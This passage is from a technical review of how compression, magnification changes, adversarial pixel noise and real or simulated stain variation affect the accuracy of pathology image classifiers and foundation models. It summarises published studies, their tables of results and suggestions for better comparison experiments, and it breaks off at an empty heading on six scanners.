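Most scanner makers still use JPEG, but some have adopted JPEG2000, according to *Learned Image Compression and Restoration for Digital Pathology* (2025). JPEG2000 replaces JPEG's wave patterns with wavelets, which are short ripples of different sizes and positions. Strong JPEG2000 compression mostly causes blurring and ringing around edges, without JPEG's grid of 8 × 8 blocks.

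Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi (2020), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*, tested both formats on three tasks. For each task, they trained an AlexNet on good-quality images and then tested it on increasingly compressed ones. They measured the compression by file size and by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 × log10(255² / mean squared error), in decibels. At 30 dB, the mean squared error is 65, equivalent to every pixel value being off by about 8 levels.

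The table shows the JPEG2000 results. Percentages are file sizes relative to the uncompressed image.

| Task and magnification | Score at the start | Score under strong compression | Lowest score | Pathologist's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining nuclei, ×10 | F1 0.83 | 0.80 at 3% | 0.3 | 3% |
| Outlining lymph node metastases, ×5 | AUC 0.81 | 0.79 at 4% | 0.4 | 1% |
| Finding lymphocytes, ×20 | F1 0.896 | 0.89 at 5% | 0.2 | 7% |

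Performance barely changed until the files shrank to about 4 or 5% of their original size, then fell steeply. JPEG2000 did better than JPEG throughout.

Chen and colleagues note that the pathologists' limits were close to the networks'. The evidence for this is slight, because only one pathologist judged each task. Each reported the strongest compression at which they would still feel comfortable working, and nobody measured whether their readings stayed correct.

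Most of the scans were at ×40, but the networks used images at ×5 to ×20. Shrinking the images had already removed much of the fine detail that compression damages. Chen and colleagues suggest this is one reason the metastasis task, at ×5, lost performance more slowly at intermediate compression levels. For a network that uses the fine texture inside nuclei at ×40, performance could hold steady over a much smaller range of compression levels.

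The lung study by Ji and colleagues supports the older pattern on newer networks, although these networks declined somewhat earlier. At a compression rate of 10, MobileNetV3's Dice score fell from 0.824 to 0.811 and SegFormer's from 0.821 to 0.800, while storage shrank from 66.0 to 6.8 gigabytes. At a rate of 15, with a PSNR of about 31 dB, SegFormer's score fell to 0.767, a loss of 6.6%. Chen's nucleus network lost only 3.5% at a similar PSNR.

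The average Dice score may understate the failure at high rates. SegFormer still scored 0.546 at a rate of 80, but by then it missed nearly all of the tumour in the slide region that the paper shows. Tumour-free tiles could explain this if the software assigns them a Dice score of 1 when the model correctly marks no tumour.

Confidence fell before the output changed. On one example tile, SegFormer's tumour score dropped from 0.95 to 0.68 at a rate of 20 and fell below the 0.5 threshold at a rate of 40. A fooling rate would not have shown any change until the score crossed that threshold.

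### Does matching compression in training explain the differences?

The prostate detector was trained on images at JPEG quality 80 and tolerated quality 15. Ji's networks were trained only on lossless copies, and their performance began to decline at fairly mild compression. Training on compressed images may help a network tolerate compression.

Chen and colleagues tested this by adding compressed images to the training set. The F1 score rose by only 0.01 for test images between 30 and 40 dB, by 0.05 to 0.09 between 21 and 27 dB, and by less than 0.04 below 21 dB. Matching seems to help with heavy compression, but there was little to gain at moderate levels, and extreme compression had removed too much detail. The scanner had already saved the nucleus and lymphocyte images at JPEG quality 70, so the original training set also contained compressed images.

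Ji's results show that something else matters as well. All four networks learned from the same lossless tiles, so the mismatch was identical, but their losses were not:

| Network | No loss | Rate 40 | Rate 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 0.821 | 0.604 | 0.546 |
| U-Net with ResNet-50 | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.546 |
| U-Net with ResNet-18 | 0.759 | 0.650 | 0.591 |
| U-Net with MobileNetV3 | 0.824 | 0.770 | 0.749 |

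Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to network type. SegFormer is a transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another, while the other three are convolutional networks, which start from small areas of the image and combine them. But ResNet-50 is convolutional and ended with the same score as SegFormer. The lung results mainly show that MobileNetV3 was unusually steady.

Other studies found the opposite about network type. Raipuria and Singhal (2022), in *Stress Testing Vision Transformers Using Common Histopathological Artifacts*, found transformers substantially more robust than convolutional networks to ten common artefacts. In MedMNIST-C, a transformer was also the most robust of five networks on average across all 12 collections.

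Mismatch also poorly explains why JPEG was among the most harmful changes in the 2026 foundation-model benchmark by Yajnik and colleagues. Foundation models learn from large slide archives, most of which probably already contain JPEG images.

So how closely the training and test compression match explains part of the difference between studies, mainly at heavy compression. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one network at different JPEG qualities and test each copy at every quality.

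### Resolution: training at ×40 and testing at ×20

The pixelation corruption imitates the mismatch mentioned earlier, in which a classifier trained on ×40 scans receives ×20 scans enlarged to fit.

Pixelation tests provide little evidence about this case. The main text of the 2022 paper gives no separate error rate for pixelation, and MedMNIST-C combines pixelation with JPEG in its published averages. PatchCamelyon is also a poor choice because its creators had already reduced the patches from ×40 to about ×10, or roughly 1 µm per pixel. Halving the resolution again imitates a move from ×10 to ×5, and the patches already lack the detail that separates ×40 from ×20.

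Using the ×20 image without enlarging it causes a different error, which pixelation does not reproduce. A patch 224 pixels wide covers 56 µm of tissue at 0.25 µm per pixel and 112 µm at 0.5, so every nucleus appears at half its usual width and the patch contains four times as much tissue.

Recent foundation models are still sensitive to such changes of scale. *Magnification-Aware Distillation (MAD)* (2025) describes a test in which a simple classifier was trained on the models' features at ×10 and then given ×40 tiles. For one large model, intersection over union (the area where prediction and truth overlap, divided by the total area they cover) fell from 0.889 to 0.576. Two widely used pathology models, UNI and Prov-GigaPath, also did notably worse. The test changed the magnification fourfold, so a step from ×40 to ×20 would probably do less harm.

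Yajnik and colleagues found that foundation models tolerated zoom well, which seems to contradict this. A likely reason is that they varied zoom by less than a factor of four, though the two studies also used different tasks and scores.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) looks at scales between the standard 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 µm per pixel, which are the only scales many foundation models train on. The researchers assume that training at scale x helps at scale y in proportion to the overlap in tissue area, which is (smaller scale / larger scale)². Training at 0.5 µm then contributes 1 at 0.5 µm and 0.44 at 0.75 µm. The average contribution from the four training scales is 0.39 at both 0.5 and 1 µm, but 0.31 at 0.75 µm, so the model should be weaker between its training scales.

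In experiments, training on continuously varying scales raised balanced accuracy by up to 4 percentage points at the in-between scales without lowering it at the standard ones. The experiments also showed that magnification was a main source of performance differences among existing foundation models.

Magnification can also change which model looks best. In *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), scoring at ×40 instead of ×20 reordered the leading models. The rank correlation between the two orders (Kendall's τ) was 0.71 to 0.78, so 11 to 15% of model pairs swapped order. A laboratory that plans to use ×40 images should therefore repeat any ×20 comparison at ×40 before choosing a foundation model.

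## Pixel noise compared with stain, blur and compression

Much of the evidence that pathology classifiers are fragile comes from pixel noise that software computes to mislead a network. Fooling rates under this noise often reach 80 to 100%, far above the rates in the prostate study, but they don't show how often stain or blur would flip a classifier's output, because no dye, lens or file format produces such noise.

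### Half a level, 150,528 times

Pixel noise can change each of the 150,528 colour values in a patch 224 pixels wide, whereas a stain, blur or JPEG change has only a few parameters. Researchers usually limit how much the noise can change any one colour value, measured in levels out of 255.

Suppose that changing any one colour value by one level moves a classifier's z by 0.0001, up for some values and down for others. Noise that moves every value by half a level in the direction that lowers z reduces z by 7.5. This takes a tumour patch from z = 3 to z = −4.5 and lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.01. Random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 mostly cancels out and typically shifts z by only 0.01. The shift from noise chosen to lower z is √(3n) times the typical random shift, where n is the number of adjustable values, or 672 times here. Real networks are more complex, but many behave roughly this way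 over very small changes.

For a stain change with two equally important parameters, the same formula gives a worst possible shift √6, or about 2.4, times the typical random shift. One random stain in eight produces at least half of the worst shift, so a laboratory will sooner or later meet a stain close to the worst in its range. For pixel noise, half of the worst shift is 336 times the typical random shift, which will not happen by accident because somebody has to compute the noise pattern and add it to the image.

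*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) makes a related distinction for photographs between average performance on common corruptions and worst-case performance on noise tailored to the classifier. Comparisons of noise with stain often confuse the effect of the type of change with the effect of how it was chosen, because they search for the noise but not for the stain change. A fair comparison would search for both, as REET does, or draw both at random.

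### Every image flipped in 2021

Foote and colleagues (2021) attacked a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, that detected tumour cells in breast tissue with 89% accuracy. Noise computed separately for each image flipped every label, even when it changed pixel values by at most half a level. Labels also flipped consistently when the noise was limited to 20% of the pixels.

For comparison, compression to about 31 dB leaves colour values off by about 7 levels, yet the nucleus network in the study by Chen and colleagues lost only 3.5% of its score. The two networks did different tasks, but the gap is large enough to show that the size of a pixel change is a poor predictor of its effect; the direction of the change matters far more.

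Foote and colleagues also computed one fixed pattern from the training images and added it to new ones. It flipped 319 of the 376 tumour images that the classifier had originally got right (84.8%). They computed and tested the pattern only on tumour images, so this rate covers only flips from "tumour" to "no tumour". The pattern pushes images towards "no tumour", which is already the correct label for benign images. If hardly any benign images flipped, the rate in a balanced test set would be about half as high.

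To check that the tissue was still readable, a pathologist twice labelled 20 tumour images whose predictions had flipped, both with and without the noise. They recognised 17 of the originals as tumour in the first round and 18 in the second, and 18 of the noisy versions in each round. These flips are therefore clear classifier errors, unlike many flips under strong blur.

### Transformers looked safer in 2022

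Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared a convolutional network, ResNet50, with a vision transformer (ViT). Both were trained to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and tested on images from 249 patients at another hospital. The table shows each model's patient-level AUC after adding noise that a gradient search found to cause errors.

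| Noise limit | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

On a second task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, ResNet50's AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.000 at the strongest of these limits. An AUC of zero means that, under the noise, the model ranked every pair of patients with different cancer types in the wrong order. Each patient's score was an average over many patches. Averaging partly cancels ordinary flips, which go in both directions, but it offers little protection when the noise pushes every patch the wrong way.

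Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology products should use transformers for their inherent protection against attacks. Their results support this advice only for faint noise. At a noise strength of 0.0015, the attack succeeded on 50.2% of 450 patches for ResNet50 and 14.4% for the transformer. At 0.1, the rates were 64.0% and 60.9%.

The limits are also very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in such tests, 0.0015 is about 0.4 of one level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the image in that format would round every value back to the original. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the running software, and someone with that much access could change the diagnosis directly. The attack is therefore implausible as a security threat, but it does measure how steeply the network's output changes with its input.

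A doctor who looked at three patches with increasing noise began to notice it at about 0.19 for ResNet50 and 0.13 for the transformer, or roughly 48 and 33 levels. These thresholds are rough because they come from one observer and three patches, but the noise in the table is about a hundred times weaker.

### One pattern against seven foundation models

Later work suggests that the advice to rely on transformers is too optimistic. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven foundation models, all vision transformers, on sorting patches of bowel tissue into nine classes. They computed one fixed pattern using UNI2-h, with a limit of 20 levels, and applied it unchanged to the other models.

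| Foundation model | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with the fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Guessing among nine equally common classes would give 11% accuracy. The fall for UNI2-h means at least 85% of the patches flipped. The pattern also worked on two convolutional networks. On a set of lung and colon images, KimiaNet fell from 92.8% to 46.9% and CSCO from 83.1% to 20.0%.

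Two control experiments in the same study show how unlikely such flips are without an attacker. Random noise with the same limit of 20 levels had a negligible effect on all seven models. When Wang and colleagues computed separate noise for each patch, accuracy on those patches dropped from 97.4% to zero, but it was still 95.0% when the same noise was added to other patches.

This reverses the usual ranking. Noise chosen by a search to flip the classifier's output is about as harmful as any change can be. Random noise does almost nothing, while the prostate detector lost accuracy under ordinary changes in brightness, contrast and stain.

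A low-pass filter, which smooths the image much as blur does, largely undid the effect of the fixed pattern but also removed detail that a pathologist needs. Noise designed with the filter in mind still fooled the network. Adding the separate fooling rates for noise and blur therefore doesn't predict their combined effect, because the blur may undo flips caused by the noise.

Accuracy fell less on whole slides than on single patches. Wang and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the patches used as input by SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides. Accuracy on one hormone-receptor test fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but overall accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. They argue that combining patches doesn't smooth out the damage. That is true of the receptor test, but the overall loss of 5 points is much smaller than the losses on single patches. The comparison is limited because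 the tasks and models differ, and an overall accuracy of 54.2% leaves less room to fall.

*The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (2025) tested three whole-slide foundation models (CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN) on six diagnostic tasks. The number of altered patches and the attack strategy mattered more than the strength of the noise. CHIEF was the most robust but still lost much of its performance.

### THUNDER: 23 models under the same noise

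Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *THUNDER*, a benchmark of 23 foundation models, including some trained only on everyday photographs. For the noise test, they trained a simple classifier on each model's features and measured the average drop in F1 score across 12 sets of tissue patches. The noise limit was 0.0015, nominally the same as the highest limit in the kidney table.

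| Foundation model | Trained on | Fall in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | Tissue images | 33.6 |
| UNI2-h | Tissue images | 34.3 |
| Phikon | Tissue images | 34.4 |
| Phikon-v2 | Tissue images | 45.6 |
| H-optimus-1 | Tissue images | 58.0 |
| DINOv2-L | Photographs | 64.5 |
| MUSK | Tissue images and text | 69.3 |

All seven are transformers, so using a transformer doesn't guarantee stability, even under very faint noise. The losses look much worse than the 14.4% success rate for the 2022 transformer. One possible reason is that some of THUNDER's tasks have many more classes, up to 32, so there are more wrong classes the noise can push an image into. Another is that THUNDER's classifiers use frozen features, whereas Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained the transformer for its task. The benchmark doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

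At a limit of 0.035, or about 9 levels, the models' performance generally fell sharply, although the noise was still invisible. A test at 0.0015 is more useful for choosing a model because the differences between models were clearer.

### Does a high noise rate predict flips from stain or blur?

There is some reason to expect sensitivity to pixel noise to be connected with sensitivity to stain, blur and compression. In the prostate study, the same patches often flipped under several changes. A network whose output changes sharply with small changes in its input might also react strongly to all of these changes. The evidence for a connection is much weaker when comparing whole classifiers.

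The 2022 kidney study comes closest to a direct test. One of its six attacks, AdvDrop, removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise, so it is the most similar of the six to compression or blur. The researchers also trained each network on noisy images and repeated the attacks. BiT is a larger convolutional network. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with the noise limit at 0.0015 and AdvDrop at the highest of its three settings.

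| Attack and training | ResNet50 | BiT | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ordinary training | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| Noise, trained against noise | 6.7% | 20.4% | 3.8% |
| Removed detail, ordinary training | 55.8% | 70.0% | 45.1% |
| Removed detail, trained against noise | 75.8% | 51.6% | 64.4% |

The transformer's large advantage under noise mostly disappears when the attack removes detail. Training against noise made ResNet50 and the transformer much harder to fool with noise but easier to fool by removing detail, while BiT improved on both. The noise rate didn't predict sensitivity to lost detail, since the trained ResNet50 was among the safest networks under noise but the worst in the last row. AdvDrop searches for the most damaging loss of detail, so these rates don't show what an ordinary JPEG setting would do.

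Besides testing pixel noise, Marza and colleagues applied 15 ordinary image changes, including blur, recolouring, rotation and cropping, and measured how much each model's features moved. Models trained on photographs generally had the steadiest features, and pathology models trained with text were steadier than those trained on images alone. Under pixel noise the order was roughly reversed, and the image-only pathology models generally did best.

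But steady features aren't the same as steady predictions. A model that ignores the texture of nuclei will have features that hardly change under blur, and it may be a poor tumour detector for the same reason. The average over the 15 changes also includes flips and crops, which have nothing to do with staining or scanning, and leaves out JPEG compression. The gap between the groups was smaller for a colour change designed for stained tissue. The reversal is therefore better evidence about image changes in general than about stain.

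The 2026 benchmark by Yajnik and colleagues suggests instead that models that resist noise may also resist stain changes. EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon-v2 consistently ranked highest across the types of change, while the two ResNets and some smaller foundation models did worse, particularly under pixel-level and stain changes.

Part of that agreement comes from the scoring, because the benchmark's average AUC doesn't adjust for differences between the models on unaltered images. If one model starts at 0.98 and another at 0.90, and both lose 0.20 under every change, the first ranks higher every time without being any more robust. The pixel-level group also includes JPEG compression and brightness changes, so a model can rank well in that group without being robust to noise.

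The two benchmarks rank models differently on resistance to noise. Yajnik and colleagues put Phikon-v2 near the top and the original Phikon among the weaker models, especially under pixel-level changes. In THUNDER, however, Phikon lost 34.4 points and Phikon-v2 lost 45.6. Phikon also scored slightly higher on unaltered images there, so a lower starting score doesn't explain its smaller loss. Since the rankings differ even for noise, neither is a good guide to how well models resist stain changes.

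Older work on photographs also gives mixed results. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), training against pixel noise helped with every kind of blur but clearly hurt performance under severe fog and low contrast. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that such training can strongly reduce robustness to common corruptions, mainly fog and contrast, and notes that two earlier studies had found gains. Fog and low contrast look a little like a pale stain, so training against noise might make classifiers more robust to poor focus but less robust to staining changes, though this guess still needs to be tested on tissue.

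Robustness to one ordinary change doesn't transfer easily to another either. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) trained networks on photographs altered in one way and tested them on photographs altered in other ways. Training on one kind of blur helped with other blurs, and training on one kind of random noise helped with other kinds, but the paper found no such overlap among the other changes, which included JPEG compression, brightness and contrast.

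In *Hierarchical Self-supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2026) report that their training method improved robustness on tissue images by an average of 54.31% against attackers with full access to the network. That gain matters if the concern is tampering, but given the AdvDrop results, a laboratory shouldn't assume that the method also protects against a blurred scan.

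On balance, a high pixel-noise rate is a poor predictor of sensitivity to stain or blur. Noise can produce a high rate in nearly every network that hasn't been trained against it, and a test can't distinguish between classifiers that all score close to 100%. A low rate isn't reassuring either, as the ResNet50 results after training show. Noise tests are useful for judging the risk of deliberate tampering and for showing that high accuracy doesn't mean a network relies on the features a pathologist would use.

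### The comparison nobody has published in full

None of these studies reports separate fooling rates for pixel noise, stain, blur and JPEG compression for the same classifiers on the same patches, with the unaltered predictions as the baseline. Such a study would need many classifiers to show how the rates are related. With the 12 foundation models in the 2026 benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 between noise and stain rates would have a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.83, which includes zero. With THUNDER's 23 models, the interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.76. Even these intervals are too narrow, because many of the models are closely related.

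A smaller study could test the connection within one classifier. Researchers would find the faintest noise that flips the prediction for each patch, then check whether the patches that need the least noise are also the ones that flip under a darker stain or a slight blur. If so, a noise search could pick out borderline patches for closer inspection, even though it can't rank classifiers. The study should also check whether the noise search adds anything to the classifier's own score, since the score's distance from the threshold may already identify the same patches without the search.

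THUNDER already has most of the software for the larger study. It computes features for blurred and recoloured patches and trains a classifier on each model's features. Running that classifier on the altered features and counting the changed predictions would extend its feature test to give fooling rates for blur and stain. The study would still need to add JPEG compression.

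## Staining and scanning differences measured on real slides

Most of the tests described so far use software to alter images, so their results apply to a laboratory only if its own slides change in the same way. The simulated change can be the wrong size, as with Hong's limits, which let a slide lose almost all its haematoxylin. Even a change of the right size can omit other differences that accompany it on real slides. Software that darkens a patch leaves every cell in place, whereas a slide that is actually darker may also be thicker, come from another dye batch and have a slightly different focus.

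Some researchers measure real stains and use the measurements as targets for a simulation. Others prepare or scan the same tissue twice, so they need no simulation.

### Simulating stains that a laboratory has produced

Schoenpflug and colleagues took the first route, using a three-step protocol. The first step is to choose target stains from a library drawn from PLISM, the dataset mentioned earlier, which covers 13 staining conditions, seven slide scanners and 46 human tissue types. The researchers dropped two conditions in which the tissue sat in haematoxylin overnight, because they considered the result unrealistically dark. That left 77 combinations of stain and scanner, each with the same 3,417 patches.

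For each combination, they measured the amount of each dye in well-stained tissue (the 95th percentile across pixels) and the angle between the two dyes' colours. The single-dye colours of Ruifrok and Johnston are about 39 degrees apart. Angles estimated from finished slides are much smaller, probably because few pixels contain only one dye.

Four measured stains serve as targets:

| Target | Haematoxylin | Eosin | Angle between colours |
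|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 0.68 | 0.63 | unchanged |
| Dark | 3.22 | 2.02 | unchanged |
| Similar colours | unchanged | unchanged | 5.0° |
| Distinct colours | unchanged | unchanged | 15.9° |

The two colour targets come from two common haematoxylin recipes, Gill's for the similar colours and Harris's for the distinct ones. The pale and dark targets are far apart. If the researchers used the natural logarithm for optical density, as values above 3 suggest, a well-stained pixel with only haematoxylin would have a red value of about 164 in the pale version and 31 in the dark one.

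In the second step, the researchers measured the stain of every test slide from ten small areas. To check that ten were enough, they repeatedly drew sets of ten from a pool of 50 areas per slide, and the estimates were stable.

In the third step, software uses stain transfer to give each patch the target stain amounts or colours, then runs the classifier on the result. Blood and some other materials have colours that neither dye produces. Where this leftover colour is strong, the software cuts it to a hundredth of its strength to avoid odd tints, so these areas may not look realistic.

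### How 306 bowel cancer models responded

The task was to detect microsatellite instability (MSI), a DNA repair fault in some bowel cancers that affects the choice of treatment. Laboratories normally find it with a genetic test or antibodies that show whether the repair proteins are present. The test slides came from 738 patients in a collection called SurGen, which the researchers did not use for training.

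The researchers trained 300 of the models on 600 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and the other six were already public. Each of the 300 uses one of three foundation models to describe the patches, and a small network to weigh them and give one score per slide. The 300 models also differ in their random starting weights and in which hospitals' slides the researchers left out of training. This variation imitates the variety of models a laboratory might receive from developers.

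The models' AUCs on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The researchers measured each model's stain sensitivity as the difference between its highest and lowest AUC across the original slides and the four simulated stains. This difference ranged from 0.007 to 0.079 across models. The table gives changes in AUC on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Stain | Models with their best AUC here | Median change | Largest loss |
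|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | – | – |
| Pale | 30 | −0.50 | −4.50 |
| Dark | 127 | +0.12 | −4.36 |
| Distinct colours | 51 | −0.07 | −3.17 |
| Similar colours | 33 | −0.57 | −7.78 |

The typical model's performance hardly changed with any of the four stains, but a few models performed much worse, so a laboratory can learn little from the median about the model it has bought.

Models with a higher AUC on the original slides tended to have a slightly smaller spread (r = −0.28, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.17), but this AUC explains only about 8% of the variance in spread. The link was stronger among models built on the foundation model UNI2-h (r = −0.51) and not significant among those built on H-Optimus-1 (r = −0.14).

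Ten models had an AUC above 0.90 and a spread below 0.03. Their AUCs were too close to rank, but the UNI2-h models among them had spreads of 0.009 to 0.013 and the H-Optimus-1 models 0.020 to 0.024. Schoenpflug and colleagues consider this difference clearer than the one in AUC. The difference is still a weak basis for choosing between two products, because the typical 95% interval for a spread was wider than the gap between the two groups, at 0.019 for the UNI2-h models and 0.031 for the H-Optimus-1 models. Chance also inflates every spread a little, because the highest of five values minus the lowest can't be negative.

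Surprisingly, the dark stain beat the original slides for many models, possibly because the simulation also acts as stain normalisation. It gives every slide the same dye amounts, whereas haematoxylin in the original slides ranged from 0.57 to 3.10. But the pale target normalises the slides just as much and was best for only 30 models, which suggests that darkness also helps. Recolouring all the slides to the average SurGen stain would separate the two effects and provide the neutral control that the experiment lacks.

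The study also doesn't count flips, and it acknowledges that scores can shift while the AUC stays the same. The 300 models have been published, so anyone could set a threshold, rerun the models on the four stains and count the patients whose result changes.

### Real amounts, artificial combinations

The pale and dark targets are close to the palest and darkest slides in SurGen, so stains like these occur. The simulated colour differences may even be too small, because angles in SurGen reached 23.6 degrees and the most distinct target was at 15.9. However, the test moves all 738 patients to the edge of the range at once. The almost fivefold difference between pale and dark is also much larger than the drift of a staining machine over a week, which Dunn and colleagues measured at 23 to 30%.

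The simulation's combinations are less realistic than its amounts. In PLISM, the conditions with more distinct colours also had less dye, with medians of 1.58 versus 2.10 for haematoxylin and 1.04 versus 1.35 for eosin. The simulation changes either the amount or the colour and keeps the other fixed. This makes it easy to tell which one caused a loss, but real staining may rarely change one without the other.

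### The same tumours, stained eight months apart

In *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead used physically repeated slides. Their network uses a slide of a lung tumour to predict whether the cancer will later spread to the brain or elsewhere in the central nervous system. Pathologists can do little better than guess at this task.

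The study includes 154 patients, 63 whose cancer spread and 91 whose cancer did not return. One laboratory prepared a slide from each tumour, all within a single day (batch A). About eight months later, it prepared another slide from each of the same tissue blocks, again all within a day (batch B). The two tissue slices from each block were 10 to 20 µm apart.

The network, a ResNet-18, scored 1,000 patches per slide, and the median was the patient's score. In each of three rounds, the researchers trained it on 118 patients and tested it on the other 36, with different test patients each time.

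They also tried to correct the colours of the test slides with Vahadane's method and CycleGAN. Vahadane's method separates the dyes and rescales them, much as Macenko's does. CycleGAN is a generative network that learns to convert images from one batch to the style of another.

| Training batch | Colour correction | AUC, same batch | AUC, other batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.81 | 0.53 |
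| A | Vahadane | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| A | CycleGAN | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| B | None | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| B | Vahadane | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| B | CycleGAN | 0.87 | 0.52 |

The network did barely better than guessing on the other batch. Macenko stain normalization didn't fix this, and the foundation model Prov-GigaPath failed in the same way.

The study tested only 108 patients across its three rounds, but the fall from 0.81 to 0.53 is too large to be chance. By a rough calculation, the 95% intervals are 0.73 to 0.89 for the 0.81, 0.42 to 0.64 for the 0.53, and 0.49 to 0.71 for the 0.60 after Vahadane's correction, so normalisation may have helped slightly.

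Differences in tissue between the two slices hardly explain why the network's performance fell to the level of guessing. The slices do contain mostly different cells, since a nucleus about 8 µm wide is unlikely to appear in both. But within batch A, the network reached 0.81 on patients who were not in its training data, so it should also work on a slice from a few cells deeper in the same tumour.

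The objection is much stronger for individual patients. If a patient's result changes between the slices, the second slice may contain less of the tissue that gave the first its high score. A count of such changes would include flips caused by tissue differences as well as those caused by staining.

Lin and colleagues suspect the stain was the cause. Batch A was visibly darker, and the dark haematoxylin hid details inside the nuclei that could be seen in batch B. Section thickness or the state of the chemicals may have differed too. Training on slides from a single day probably made the problem worse, because the network had no examples of day-to-day variation from which to learn to ignore it. The result strongly suggests a risk in training on one batch for a subtle task, but it is a poor estimate of how much performance a product trained on slides from many hospitals would lose.

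After colour correction with Vahadane's method, nuclei from batch B still showed more detail than those from batch A. CycleGAN matched the colours better but made nuclei look larger and more irregular. In another study, *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, Macenko normalisation lowered the average AUC from 0.753 to 0.701 with one foundation model and from 0.761 to 0.688 with another.

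### What recolouring can't imitate

Real overstaining can hide nuclear detail that stain simulations keep. Suppose a nucleus has an optical density of 0.8 and a small body inside it has a density of 1.0. Software that simulates 50% more dye raises these to 1.2 and 1.5, so the inner body still has a quarter more dye than its surroundings. In a truly overstained nucleus, the surroundings may take up dye until the inner body no longer stands out. This difference may be partly why the simulated dark stain did the MSI models so little harm.

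Schoenpflug and colleagues note that their simulation also leaves out fixation time, section thickness, dehydration, tissue folds, air bubbles, and the scanner's sharpness, compression and focus. They describe the protocol as a focused stress test of stain colour and strength, which seems fair.

The largest loss of AUC in the simulation was 0.078, while Lin's network lost 0.28 when trained on batch A and 0.22 when trained on batch B. The studies also differ in task, network and training data, so this gap doesn't establish that the simulation is too mild. The MSI models were trained on slides from many hospitals and Lin's network on slides from one day's work in one laboratory, which could account for most of the gap.

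A better comparison would use the same network for both. Springenberg, Frommholz and colleagues (2022), in *From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers*, designed a test of this kind for two collections of breast tissue. They train a classifier on collection A, then test it on four sets of images:

- new images from A
- images from B
- images from A that a CycleGAN has recoloured to look like B
- images from B recoloured to look like A

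If the classifier fails on B and on the recoloured images from A, colour alone is enough to break it. If it fails only on B, then something else about B is responsible. (A CycleGAN can alter tissue, as Lin's did, though Springenberg and colleagues chose a network structure meant to preserve it.)

Lin and colleagues recoloured the test slides only towards the training batch. This failed, perhaps because the recolouring was poor or because colour wasn't the problem, and the results don't show which. Recolouring batch A test slides to look like batch B would help distinguish these explanations. If the AUC then fell from 0.81 to about 0.53, colour would be a sufficient explanation.

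### Rescanning isolates the scanner, restaining does not isolate the dye

When a laboratory scans one glass slide on two machines, the cells, section thickness and dye are the same in both images, so any difference in the classifier's output comes from the scanning. The test can't show which part of the scanner is responsible, because the lens, light source, colour processing, focus and compression all change at once. Software must also align the two images before patches can be compared directly, since a patch that starts 20 µm further to the left contains different cells. The test is still close to ideal for checking whether a new scanner would change a patient's result.

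The effect of restaining is harder to isolate because laboratories normally stain a fresh slice, which brings new cells, possibly a different thickness, and another day's chemicals. In *Fragile neural networks*, Folmsbee, Johnson and colleagues (2019) reduced this problem by aligning neighbouring slices of mouth cancers to compare matching regions. They found that minor shifts in colour and lighting could lead to extremely poor classification. However, alignment can't make the cells identical, and their network predates foundation models.

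A control would help more than alignment. Suppose a laboratory cuts three neighbouring slices from each tumour, stains two in the same bath and sends the third to another hospital. If results differ for 4% of patients between the two slices from the same bath, and for 11% between slices from different hospitals, then the different cells in each slice could explain roughly 4 of the 11 points. Lin and colleagues had no pairs from the same bath. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used 30 slices from one tumour of each of 14 types, but each slice went to a different hospital laboratory, so it had no such pairs either.

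The researchers scanned the study's slides on three machines, so the results also help show whether the laboratory or the scanner changes the colours more. When they extracted the dyes' colours and plotted them, the points grouped mostly by scanner and much less by laboratory.

The 2026 protocol seems to contradict this. In its journal version, the angle between the dyes' colours in PLISM varies more between staining conditions (a standard deviation of 3.7 degrees) than between scanners (1.9 degrees), while haematoxylin strength varies slightly more between scanners. The preprint by Schoenpflug and colleagues had the same numbers with the labels swapped, so the PLISM data no longer support its claim that scanners affect the dyes' colours more than staining does. The journal version is more believable because its text agrees with its eosin figures, and the preprint's did not. The library is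 public, so anyone can check the numbers.

Both findings may be right. PLISM includes staining conditions that its makers designed to have unusually distinct colours, which widens the differences between stains. The 30 hospital laboratories used their ordinary routines. The second study is probably the better guide for a hospital with a normal staining routine, and it suggests that a new scanner deserves at least as much attention as a new dye batch.

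### Six scanners, one set of slides

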